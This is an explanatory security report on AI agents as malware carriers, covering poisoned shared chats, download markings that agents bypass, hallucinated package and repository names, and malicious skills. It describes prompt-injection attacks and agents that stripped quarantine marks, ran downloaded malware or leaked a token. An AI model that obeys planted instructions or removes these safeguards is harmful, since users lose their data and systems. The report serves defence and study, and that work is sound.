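Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) explains how attackers prepare such a page. They get ChatGPT to write the guide, edit the conversation until only the helpful-looking part remains, and use ChatGPT's sharing feature to create a public link. Then they buy an advertisement or manipulate search rankings to bring in readers. In a parallel campaign, shared ChatGPT conversations with instructions for installing Atlas, OpenAI's browser, led to the same malware.

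This is a borderline case of an agent carrying malicious content. The attacker used ChatGPT and shaped what it wrote, while the victim never asked it anything. The page had ChatGPT's name, familiar layout and trusted web address, but in most other respects it was an ordinary malicious web page. All of its content was visible, so a search for hidden text would have found nothing.

An agent could still become a carrier in the full sense if it found such a page while looking for help with a full disk and repeated the steps to its user. Huntress does not report that this has happened.

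### How the campaigns developed in 2026

During 2026 attackers heavily used Claude's sharing features, often to target people who wanted to install Claude. Early in the year they used artifacts, which are pages that users create with Claude and can publish. VPN Central's *MacOS Users Targeted by Malware Through Claude AI Artifacts and Google Ads* reports that one campaign reached more than 15,000 potential victims. That figure includes people who saw a fake Apple support article on the publishing site Medium, and it is not a count of infections.

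In May a security engineer, Berk Albayrak, flagged a shared Claude chat that posed as an official installation guide for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. TechRepublic's *Mac Users Warned Over Fake Claude Install Instructions* notes that the chat was attributed to "Apple Support". The attackers had chosen that as their display name, as Cyber Security News explains in its account of a similar campaign in June. The security company Zscaler linked the June campaign to 22 Google Ads campaign IDs in eight days.

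Attackers also moved from lesser-known sites to the assistants' own. VPN Central's *Hackers abuse Claude.ai shared chats to spread ClickFix instructions and MacSync malware* reports that the security company Trend Micro found 92 malicious site names on GitLab Pages, a free hosting service, before some of the activity shifted to shared Claude chats. The shift suggests attackers valued the claude.ai address, though the count of site names does not show whether that address fooled more people.

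At least some of these pages did damage. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* describes another case, in which a person looking for installation instructions clicked a sponsored result, landed on a shared Claude conversation labelled "Shared by Apple Support" and ended up with data-stealing malware. In July, IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) reported that attackers had used a malicious Claude artifact to distribute SectopRAT, a program for controlling a computer remotely, to 29 organisations.

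Attackers also continued to abuse ChatGPT's features. An alert from Azerbaijan's national cybersecurity team, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, describes shared ChatGPT pages with a fake notice that the web version was unavailable. The notice directed people to a malicious copy of the desktop application.

In September, Huntress found attackers using a Custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that any user can set up and publish. The attackers named it "Plus 5.6" to make it look like an official model. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it sent visitors to a fake security check, which told them to run a Windows command that could give the attackers access to their files, screen and webcam. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) adds that the campaign targeted people who searched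 for ChatGPT on Google. This case is closer than a saved conversation to an agent harming its own user, although the attackers had set up the assistant from the start.

The total harm is hard to estimate. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reported in October that the malware-analysis company ANY.RUN had examined 1,258 submissions involving fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides. People sent these in for testing, and many may never have infected anyone. Sophos, which monitors companies' systems for attacks, reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI. It confirmed 34 as attacks involving AI in any form, so infections through shared conversations were probably rare among its customers.

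The companies that run the assistants could make these pages less convincing by blocking display names such as "Apple Support" and clearly labeling shared pages as another user's work. Malwarebytes advises people never to run commands copied from random pages or forums, even on a legitimate domain. Programmers will find that rule hard to follow because many genuine developer tools install through a pasted command. They can at least copy the command from the developer's own documentation and avoid using an advertisement to get there.

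## What happens to safety warnings when an agent downloads the file?

Many of the warnings disappear if the agent downloads the file with a command-line tool, but most of them probably still appear if it uses an ordinary browser. Windows and macOS base these warnings partly on an origin marking, a hidden label that the downloading program is supposed to attach to the file. Browsers attach it, but common command-line tools, which coding agents often use to download files, do not.

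No company that makes agents seems to have published a full account of what its product does with these markings. The best evidence comes from the operating systems' rules, two recorded incidents and one demonstration.

### What the markings contain and what reads them

The Windows version is called Mark of the Web. Eric Lawrence, a browser engineer, explains on his blog text/plain (2016) that it is a small hidden stream of data attached to the file. It contains a number for the zone the file came from, where 3 means the internet, 4 means a restricted site, and lower numbers mean trusted sites, the company network or the computer itself. Since Windows 10, it can also hold the addresses of the file and the page that linked to it. Browsers, mail programs and chat programs write the mark when they save a file.

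Several checks depend on the mark. When someone double-clicks a marked program, Windows looks up its reputation through Microsoft's SmartScreen service, checks its digital signature and asks the user to confirm. This also works for programs downloaded in Chrome or Firefox, because those browsers write the mark too, as text/plain's *SmartScreen Application Reputation, with Pictures* (2023) explains. Office opens marked documents in Protected View, a restricted mode that blocks many kinds of malicious content. Since 2022, Office for Windows has also blocked macros in files marked as coming from the internet, as Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes. Windows passes most other marked files to their application without a warning and prompts only for types classified as dangerous, according to text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2024).

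On a Mac, the quarantine attribute stores a flag, the time of the download, the name of the downloading app and an identifier for the event, according to *Sandboxing makes quarantine flags almost meaningless* (2019) on the Mac blog The Eclectic Light Company. Gatekeeper is the check that uses this attribute. When someone first opens downloaded software, it verifies that the software comes from a registered developer, that Apple has scanned it for known malware and that nobody has altered it since. It then asks the user for approval, according to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*.

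An Apple support engineer wrote in the forum thread *macOS 14.5 marks files opened in non-notarized apps with quarantine attribute* that quarantine generally does not apply to documents, although macOS checks document types that can contain code.

Both systems rely on apps to cooperate. A Mac app quarantines the files it creates only if its developer or Apple has turned on a setting for that app. The Eclectic Light Company's *Who decides to quarantine files?* (2025) found that Apple does this for several BitTorrent programs. Any app with permission to change a file can also remove its quarantine attribute, which is why The Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine and the quarantine flag* (2020) calls the system a "gentleman's agreement".

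### How a file loses its marking

The most important download route for agents is the command line. curl, a standard tool for fetching files, leaves no marking on either Windows or macOS. Scripts that download files through common Windows programming functions may not leave one either. In November 2025 a Mac user downloaded the same app with Safari and with curl, and described the result in *Apps downloaded via curl bypass Gatekeeper even with "App Store only" security setting* (2025). The Mac blocked the Safari copy but opened the curl copy without any warning.

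This is one user's forum post, but it fits the published rules. An unmarked app skips the approval request and the block on software from outside the App Store. macOS should still scan it for known malware, since Apple says this check applies to all software the first time it opens, however it arrived.

On Windows, an agent can bypass the checks even when the file has a mark. Many agents start programs from a command line, which, according to text/plain, does not trigger the warnings that appear after a double-click.

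Copying a code repository to a Mac usually leaves no marking. In another thread, *macOS Gatekeeper gatekeeping text files?*, an Apple engineer explains that the most common programs for Git, the system programmers use to share code, do not quarantine what they download. The engineer considers this correct because these programs are "not user-facing". That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent. The person who types a Git command has chosen the repository, whereas someone who asks an agent to set up a tool may never learn which repository it used. (A repository can also contain text files that coding agents obey, and no marking guards against those.)

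Whether files extracted from an archive, such as a ZIP, keep the mark depends on the program that opens it. Windows Explorer passes the mark on to every file it extracts, and files extracted from a quarantined ZIP on a Mac normally inherit the quarantine attribute. 7-Zip, a popular free alternative for Windows, has offered to pass on the mark only as an option, and still dropped it by default in August 2026, according to Cyber Security News' *7-Zip Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Lets Malicious Files Evade Windows SmartScreen* (2026). On the Mac, Unit 42's *Gatekeeper Bypass* found that certain archive and virtualization tools, and some of Apple's command-line tools, do not enforce the quarantine attribute.

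Even careful copying can remove the mark that triggers a file's warning. Windows cannot store the mark on a USB stick that uses the older FAT32 format. Microsoft says files downloaded by OneDrive's sync program don't have the mark, so a file can lose its warning by passing through a shared OneDrive folder.

An agent's script that converts a downloaded document to another format will also usually produce an unmarked file, even if the original was marked. The script creates a new file and does not have to copy the old file's marking. By default, for example, Mac apps do not quarantine the files they create.

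### The supplier's spreadsheet, downloaded two ways

Suppose one of the packaging suppliers' price lists is an Excel workbook with a malicious macro, and the employee uses a Windows PC with Microsoft's default settings. The employee can download the file in a browser, or an agent can download it by running curl on the same computer.

| Step | Employee's browser | Agent using curl |
|---|---|---|
| The file arrives | The browser may warn about it, then marks it as coming from the internet | No browser warning and no mark |
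| The employee double-clicks it | Windows probably shows no warning of its own, but Excel opens the file in Protected View | No warning, and Excel opens the file for normal editing |
| The macro tries to run | Excel blocks it and offers no button to allow it | Excel disables it but offers a button to enable it |

The employee has to open the file's Properties window and tick a box marked Unblock to run the macro in the copy the browser downloaded. Microsoft designed the block this way because people too easily clicked the old button for enabling macros. That button appears again in the copy the agent downloaded, and an employee who believes the agent prepared the file has a reason to click it. Antivirus software may still recognise the macro in either copy.

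The download method matters less for Office documents on a Mac, because Microsoft's macro block applies only to Office for Windows. It matters more if the download is a program. If the employee asks the agent to install the document viewer recommended in a supplier's false notice, Gatekeeper may show an approval prompt when the agent downloads the viewer with Safari but not when it uses curl.

In the original example, the agent combined the price lists into a new workbook. If it copied only the prices, the missing mark matters little. But if it used the supplier's workbook as a template and kept the macros, the employee gets a file that contains the attacker's code and looks like the agent's work.

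Whether Excel then blocks the macro depends on how the employee receives the workbook. If they download it from the agent's website, the browser should mark it as an internet file, which restores Protected View and the macro block. However, any address stored with the mark will be that of the agent's website, so an investigator who reads it later will not learn that the file came from the supplier. If the agent saves the workbook to a folder that OneDrive syncs to the employee's PC, the file arrives without a mark.

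There seems to be no published test of how often agents keep macros or formulas when they combine or convert workbooks. Formulas can also retrieve data from outside a spreadsheet, and the macro block does not cover them.

Email provides a better-documented example of active content in something an agent creates. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to its user's inbox without approval. The messages could include images stored on outside websites, and opening a message was enough to make the mail program request them. An attacker who had injected instructions into the agent could use that request to receive private data, including working download links to the user's files.

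### What current agents do with markings

The clearest documentation covers browser agents, but it deals with permission to download and does not mention markings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for its browser extension. In the most cautious, Claude asks before downloading a file, even on a site where the user has told it to act freely. In the default mode of the newer side panel, Claude checks its own actions and interrupts the user less often. In the third mode, Claude does not ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

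Anthropic also prohibits downloads from untrusted sources in every mode, but the guide does not define "untrusted". Downloads are not on the guide's list of actions that always need explicit permission. In the two more permissive modes, Claude can therefore apparently download a file without asking if it considers the source safe, which is hard to judge when the supplier is unfamiliar.

The extension downloads files using a permission that Anthropic lists among those it requests from Chrome. The files it downloads therefore probably get the same marking as any other file Chrome saves, but Anthropic does not confirm this.

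OpenAI was stricter with its Atlas browser, whose agent could not download files or access the rest of the computer at launch, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). This avoided the problem of markings but left the agent without a useful ability. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to its desktop app and a Chrome extension. It does not appear to have published how those handle the markings on downloaded files.

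The evidence for coding agents comes from incidents. On 23 April 2026, the security company Field Effect detected an infection on a Mac where Claude Code was running in Cursor, a programming tool with its own agent features. The download site had been linked to fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code, and Field Effect believes attackers tricked the operator into having the agent follow malicious instructions. The agent downloaded a file with curl, cleared its attributes, made it executable and ran it. The file installed AMOS, the same data-stealing program that infected the Mac of the user who followed a shared ChatGPT conversation. Less than two minutes passed between the first download and the upload of stolen data.

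Clearing the attributes was probably unnecessary, since curl does not add a quarantine mark. The user did see a password dialog, but it came from the malware, which had imitated a macOS request. Field Effect also found the attack harder to spot because coding agents normally download and run scripts.

Elastic, another security company, mentions a 2026 Claude Code session with permission prompts turned off. The agent fetched an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection, then tried to remove its quarantine mark and re-sign it. Elastic does not say whether the program was malicious or whether anyone had told the agent to remove the mark.

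Neither case shows how often agents do this, but an agent would not need malicious instructions to try it. Programmers routinely remove quarantine marks when macOS blocks a tool they trust, and the Apple engineer in the thread about text files recommends removing them from a project's files. An agent that runs into a Gatekeeper warning could treat it as an error to fix. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists several malicious programs that remove the mark or use curl to avoid it.

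Agent makers could close part of this gap by having their download tools add the marking. Windows provides a function for this, and accepts a general internet label when the exact source is unknown. A Mac app can turn on Apple's *LSFileQuarantineEnabled* setting, which quarantines the files the app creates. It is less clear whether the setting would cover files fetched by a separate tool that the agent starts, such as curl.

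Marking everything would also cause problems. In the Apple thread, a company's management software had quarantined ordinary data files from Git, and macOS offered to throw them away when a programmer tried to open them. Another user complained of having to approve hundreds of work files one at a time. People who face that many warnings will look for a way to turn them off, or ask their agent to do it. Marking only programs and documents that can contain code would be more practical.

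### Can a web page make an agent download a file?

*Scamlexity*, a 2025 paper from Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, describes a test of Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity. In the scenario, a scammer sends a message that seems to come from a doctor's office, with a link to recent blood test results. The recipient asks Comet to deal with it.

The link led to a page with a checkbox for proving that the visitor is human. Comet should have stopped there and asked its user to complete the check. But the page also contained invisible text telling the agent that this was a special version of the check, which it was allowed to solve by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, and the browser downloaded a harmless file.

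The trick adapts ClickFix to an agent. It presented the click as a way to finish the task rather than telling Comet to abandon the task, so an agent that looked only for orders to ignore its user might have missed it.

Guardio gives no success rate for this test. In its separate test with a fake shop, Comet sometimes refused to buy anything and sometimes asked the user to take over, so the download may not have worked every time either. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Guardio saying the method also worked on ChatGPT's agent.

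The demonstration stopped at the download. Guardio says a real attacker could have planted malware without the user's knowledge, but a program in the Downloads folder does nothing until someone runs it. Guardio does not report whether the file was marked as a download. It probably was, because Comet uses the same underlying software as Chrome, and SmartScreen or Gatekeeper would then have checked a malicious program when the user opened it. Those checks would help less with a convincing document, because a patient waiting for test results has good reason to open a file that seems to contain them.

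### When an agent is the safer place to open a file

An agent that works on a remote computer can be safer than an employee's own browser, at least at first. If the agent opens a malicious file, the malware runs on a temporary machine that holds none of the employee's saved passwords or company files, unless the employee has given the agent access to them. Guardio describes the browser of OpenAI's agent as sandboxed, meaning cut off from the rest of the user's computer, so a file that Guardio's trick downloaded would presumably have stayed in the sandbox.

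Isolation on the user's computer is weaker protection. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* describes how researchers at Accomplish AI used a previously unknown Linux flaw to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork out of a virtual machine on a Mac. The agent could then reach the Mac's files, including any keys and cloud passwords stored there. Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default.

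An employee who only needs the prices is safer with a plain table that the agent copies out on the remote computer than with the original workbook in Protected View, because the table has no macro to turn back on.

But a file that causes no trouble in the sandbox may still be harmful. A macro written for Excel on Windows will usually do nothing on a remote Linux machine, and many of the programs agents use to read spreadsheets never run macros at all. The agent could read the prices correctly, see nothing wrong and pass on the original workbook. A company can scan files before releasing them, but otherwise the employee's protection depends on how the workbook reaches their PC. A browser download should restore the mark and its warnings, while a synced folder would deliver the macro without them.

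## How does malicious code pass from an agent into a software project?

Malicious code usually gets from an agent into a software project through the name of a package, repository or web service that the agent adds to the project. Every computer that later builds or runs the project fetches whatever that name leads to. Recent models invent about 4 to 5% of the package names they mention, and an attacker can register an invented name before anyone requests it. Attackers seem to have registered few of these names so far, and the best-documented compromises of 2026 involved real packages.

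### From one install command to the customers

In the supplier comparison, the agent wrote a script that fetches exchange rates, and a colleague in IT scheduled it to run on a company server. If the script needs a package to read the data, the agent runs a command that installs the package and all the packages it depends on, which can be dozens. The agent then adds the package's name to a file that lists what the project needs, and saves that file to the company's shared repository.

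After that, the package can spread without anyone making another decision. The colleague's computer installs everything on the list, and so does the build server, which assembles and tests the software whenever somebody changes it. If the company ships the program as a container image, a copy bundled with everything it needs to run, the package goes to customers too.

An attack in March 2026 on litellm, a Python package that many AI tools use to connect to language models, shows how far such attacks can reach. LiteLLM's *Security Update* warned anyone who had installed the package themselves that day, anyone who had built a container image with the latest version during a window of about five hours, and anyone whose other software had installed litellm automatically.

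Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes a worm that hit 170 npm packages and used their installation scripts to run as soon as someone installed one. An agent that installs such a package just to see whether it works has therefore run the attacker's code before anyone can review the agent's finished script. The litellm malware ran every time Python started, whatever the program, according to FutureSearch (2026), which discovered it.

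A build server can be more useful to an attacker than a laptop because it may have permission to publish the software. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes how, in August 2026, an attacker got the release server of a JavaScript tool with 671,000 monthly downloads to install the attacker's code. The install script ran with permission to publish. The attacker used that permission to release ten malicious versions under the tool's real name, so anyone who updated got malware from a publisher they already trusted.

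That attacker did not need an agent, but another attacker used one to do much the same thing. In February 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token released a version of Cline, a popular coding agent, that silently installed a second program. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account that the attacker got the token by putting instructions in the title of a bug report, which an AI bot that sorted the project's reports read and followed. The bot thus led to an unwanted program on the computers of Cline users who had never dealt with it. The 4,000 in the headline counts downloads, so the number of affected machines may be lower.

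### When the "not found" error disappears

A wrong package name normally causes an error. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a database tool's documentation in July 2025 and getting a "not found" message, because nobody had ever published the package that the documentation named. A person who sees that message usually stops and looks for the right name. If someone had registered the wrong name, Eriksen would have seen only a request to confirm the installation, and he says he would have agreed, as everyone does.

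Once an attacker registers the name, neither a person nor an agent gets that error. A person might still notice that the package is a week old or that its publisher is unknown. An agent trying to get a script working has just seen a step succeed, and it has little reason to go back unless it has instructions to check the package's history. Checking that the package exists no longer helps, because the attacker has created it.

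### How often do models invent package names?

The best-known study tested models from 2023 and 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models programming tasks and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They took package names from any install commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist in the registries. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-weight models.

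Registering an invented package name helps an attacker only if a model produces that name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. But 81% of the invented names never came from more than one model, so an attacker would usually need to know which model the victims used.

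The most careful figures for 2026 come from Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the names did not exist when the model produced them. Between one in 47 and one in 30 answers contained at least one such name. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was 4.80% of names.

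These numbers come from a correction that lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, mainly because Churilov had first counted many correct package references as inventions. In Python, the name a program uses for a package can differ from the name in the registry. For example, code that uses the image-processing package opencv-python refers to it as "cv2".

Churilov concludes that the newer models match the best commercial models of 2024, but the comparison is only rough. Churilov counted package names in install commands and in the code itself, while the earlier study relied heavily on asking models to list packages. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. None of the five is among the strongest models available now, and none could search the web or check a registry, as a coding agent usually can. The 4 to 5% therefore measures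 what models write from memory, and agents that check before they install should do better.

Small models invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average. Giving them relevant documents cut this to 11.5%. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that programmers can run on their own computers. The rate of invented names was 0 to 10% for routine requests, but 40 to 73% for prompts designed to draw them out. A company that uses a small local model to keep its code private may therefore increase this risk.

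### Do attackers register them?

Within roughly six months, someone had registered 25 (about 1%) of the 2,282 invented package names in Churilov's study. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may belong to researchers who register names to keep attackers from getting them.

All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a single registration could reach customers of several AI companies. PyPI's security team and Socket, a security company, reviewed an earlier, longer version of the list and found only 53 names that an outsider could register. Churilov had mistakenly left that version on the open web for six months, but attackers did not appear to take advantage. Someone registered one of the 104 published names, the same rate as for unpublished names, though the comparison was too small to rule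 out a modest effect.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once belonged to malware. npm has put its own placeholders on 13 of them, which should keep attackers from reusing them.

Two harmless tests show that people or programs do install invented packages. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models often recommended a package called huggingface-cli, a garbled name for a real tool from the AI company Hugging Face. Lanyado published an empty package under that name in early 2024. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison reports that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. It is unclear how many of these downloads followed a model's advice, because wrong names also spread through documentation. Aikido, a security company, thinks Alibaba was lucky that Lanyado claimed the name before an attacker did.

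*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of Aikido, traces another name, react-codeshift, to a batch of 47 model-written skills that someone added to a public repository in October 2025. A skill is an add-on containing instructions, and often scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the repository, one of them into more than 30 of their own, and somebody translated the skill into Japanese. By January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories, and Eriksen registered it to keep it safe.

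The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from automated scanners, and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill. That is plausible, but the published figures cover only five days after the first and do not identify the downloaders. The spread of the invented name is better established, and it means that improving the model would not have been enough, because once the name was in a file, an agent whose model never invents anything could still have installed the package.

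### Repositories with the wrong owner

GitHub, where most public code is stored, identifies a repository by its owner and its name. People tend to remember only the name, so if an employee asks a coding agent to clone (copy) a project called librepods, the model has to supply the owner and may guess. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits these guesses, called HalluSquatting. The attacker picks a currently popular project, asks several models for its address many times, and registers the incorrect owner they give most often as an account name. The attacker then uses that account to publish a repository that has the expected name and contains instructions for agents.

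This combines two of the routes described earlier, since an invented name leads the agent to an injection. It can also work faster than a malicious package, because the agent may follow the instructions as soon as it reads the files.

The researchers asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic how to clone 15 projects, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong address in 0.9% of answers about five famous older projects and 92.4% of answers about ten projects from 2025, probably because most of the 2025 projects were too new to be in the models' training data. Only 27% of the answers about the new projects contained an owner's name that an attacker could register, so the 92.4% overstates the attacker's opportunity, as Unit 42's 37% did for web addresses. Many of the wrong answers named an existing owner, and others gave a placeholder such as "username".

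Models from all three companies made the mistake of using the project's name as the owner's name, so an attacker can guess the resulting address without querying any model. In the combined answers from all six models, the most common address was open to registration for five of the ten new projects and genuine for three others.

In tests with Cursor CLI, the command-line version of the coding tool Cursor, the agent got the repository's address right in 877 of 939 runs when it searched the web first and in 4 of 442 when it did not. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to clone librepods, and was always wrong, but it searched 80% of the time when asked to print the command for cloning it. Gemini 3 Flash almost always searched on the first request and rarely on the second.

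Spira and colleagues then registered the most common wrong address for librepods and tested six coding assistants, running each combination of assistant, model and attack 20 times. In most tests, the attack was meant to make the agent run a script that collected passwords and keys. In the others, it was meant to misuse the agent's own tools, for example to send the attacker a summary of the conversation or tell the user to visit a link.

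| Assistant and model | Attacker's aim | Fetched the fake repository | Attack then worked | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Run a script | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Misuse tools | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Run a script | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Run a script | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Misuse tools | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 35% |
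| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Run a script | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Run a script | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Run a script | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |

In the top row, Cursor fetched the fake repository in 7 of 20 trials, or 35%. It ran the script in 5 of those 7, or 71%. Multiplying the two gives 5 of 20, or 25%. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, so most of the differences between the assistants may be chance. (The paper prints Cline's second figure as 9 of 20, but its overall rate of 45% shows that it means 9 of the 11 that fetched the repository.)

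The paper's abstract gives the rate at which models invented repository addresses as up to 85%, but its introduction gives it as up to 100%. The tables support 100%. Windsurf fetched the fake repository every time, and in 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a new project, the model never gave the right address.

The overall rates probably exaggerate the danger for a typical new project. The fake librepods address made up 57% of the six models' answers on average, while no single address exceeded about 35% for any of the ten other new projects. Three of the assistants also read the hostile files only after a follow-up question from the user, such as how to run the project. Agents are also changing quickly. With Gemini 3 Flash and a plain request to clone librepods, a January version of Cursor CLI was wrong in at least 65% of runs, and the April version in about 6%. The assistants were weakest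 after the fetch, when none refused to run the script on the basis of its contents.

### Skills with shortened names

The same paper tested skills from ClawHub, a store for OpenClaw and similar personal assistants. Here the models' errors came more from misreading the request than from lacking knowledge. Asked to install "skill vetter", one of the store's most popular skills, OpenClaw dropped the word "skill" and looked for one called "vetter", which nobody had registered. It did this in 38 of 40 trials with four models. The researchers blame ClawHub's installation guide, which the assistant reads at each request and which repeats "skill" so often that the model treats the word as filler.

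Other skills have a display name that differs from their registered name, so even someone who copies the title from the store's page can send the assistant to the wrong name. Across 14 skills, 127 of 140 requests (91%) led to a name that an attacker could have registered. The researchers chose those 14 because their names had one of the two weaknesses, so the 91% does not apply to the store's more than 56,000 other skills.

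Once installed, a malicious skill usually worked. Three assistants running Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the attacker the user's conversations and gave the attacker control of the command line in every trial. Claude Opus 4.6 did both whenever it had the skill, but it picked the fake skill in only 8 of 10 trials, for an overall rate of 80%. GPT-5.4 Codex leaked the conversations every time but gave up control in only 4 of 10 trials, because it read the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them. The researchers installed the malicious skill privately and multiplied the rate at which agents picked it by the rate at which the attack then worked, so they did not test whether ClawHub's malware checks would have stopped it.

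The companies' replies suggest that no one has accepted responsibility for the problem. GitHub said that letting people register unused names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the agents. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the report did not qualify for their bug bounty programmes, and OpenClaw said that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it. NanoClaw, one of the three assistants, pointed out that its agents run in isolated containers, so the attacker would have controlled only the container. Cline said it would consider warnings, and ClawHub was considering reserving risky names and making assistants search before they install. For now, a user can keep the agent from guessing the address by providing it in full.

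### Scam addresses in generated code

Code can also send data to an attacker without installing anything. In November 2024 a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a trading site that had no official interface for programs. ChatGPT wrote code that connected to a fake interface and sent it the private key to the user's wallet. After several rounds of fixing errors, the user ran the script and lost about $2,500 within half an hour. The attackers had spread documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites where programmers, and companies collecting training data, would find it.

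Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, looked for more cases of language models writing malicious web addresses into code. They started with two public lists of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that still worked. Language models read each page and wrote an ordinary programming request that the page's content might answer. The researchers gave these requests to four models, including GPT-4o, and checked every web address in the resulting code with three detection services. On average, 4.24% of the generated programs contained an address that at least one service flagged as malicious.

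The researchers then took 1,377 requests that had caused all four models to produce a malicious address and tried them on seven newer models from 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of the answers contained one, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 doing best. The original four would score close to 100% on these requests because of how they were selected, so the results don't show that the newer models are worse. They also don't measure how often this happens in everyday programming. Even the 4.24% comes from requests modelled on scam pages, so it measures how often models repeat a scam when someone asks for what the scammers pretend to offer.

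The request for an exchange-rate script is of that general type, because many small services offer such data and few people know their addresses. A package scanner would not flag a script that merely contacts the wrong service. The researchers found that safety filters and agents that consult documents helped little, and they recommend checking each address after the model has written the code. These checks will still miss some scam sites, because the models in the study produced the addresses of 62 that a major list had missed and has since added.

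### When the package is real

A package can fool an agent without having an invented name. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink and attributes to a North Korean group. On 28 February 2026, a change to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency, added a package for launching new tokens. The project's records list Claude Opus as co-author of the change. The package contained no malware, but it depended on a second package that posed as a data validator and stole passwords and keys. According to The Hacker News (2026), anyone who installed the trading program also got both packages.

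The attackers kept the campaign going by putting the bait and the malware in separate packages. When npm removed an earlier version of the malicious package in October 2025, they published the same code under a new name that day and pointed the bait package to it. The bait package kept its history and whatever reputation it had built up. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

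Pezo argues that the attackers were writing for coding agents more than for people, because the packages' descriptions contain long passages praising how well the packages work. Attackers can also test a description on the same models their victims use, which they cannot do with human programmers. The only evidence that agents were fooled more often than people is the openpaw-graveyard change and a post by another agent, which said it had used the bait package for a function it needed. This evidence is thin, and a credit to Claude as co-author doesn't show whether the model or its user chose the package.

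The litellm attack shows that an agent's software can install malware without any decision by the model. A FutureSearch employee had Cursor set up to start a tool server, a program that gives the agent extra abilities. The server needed litellm but did not specify a version, so on 24 March Cursor's automatic start-up fetched the newest one, which attackers had uploaded minutes before. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* emphasises that there was no prompt injection. The employee noticed only because a bug in the malware started thousands of processes and froze the computer. When he asked Claude to investigate, Claude first attributed the suspicious code to its own normal activity, and found the cause only after he pressed it.

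FutureSearch later counted 47,000 downloads of the malicious litellm release in 46 minutes and found that 88% of the packages that depend on litellm had no protection against it. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a similar download total.

Pinning litellm to an exact version would have kept the malicious release out, as would waiting even a day before installing new releases. Neither precaution would have done much against PromptMink, whose malicious package had been on npm for almost five months when openpaw-graveyard added the bait. To catch it, someone would have had to examine the dependencies of the package that the agent proposed.

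## Can instruction files and add-on skills turn an agent against its user?

Yes. Coding agents follow instructions in certain text files as part of their normal work, so whoever writes such a file can direct the agent. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that a text file in a customer's Downloads folder had led an agent to try to install malware, which the company blocked. Skills, the add-ons that teach an agent a task, carry the same risk and spread through public stores. The two largest studies classified fewer than 1% of skills as malicious, but in one of them that was still more than 3,000 skills.

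### Why a text file can act like a program

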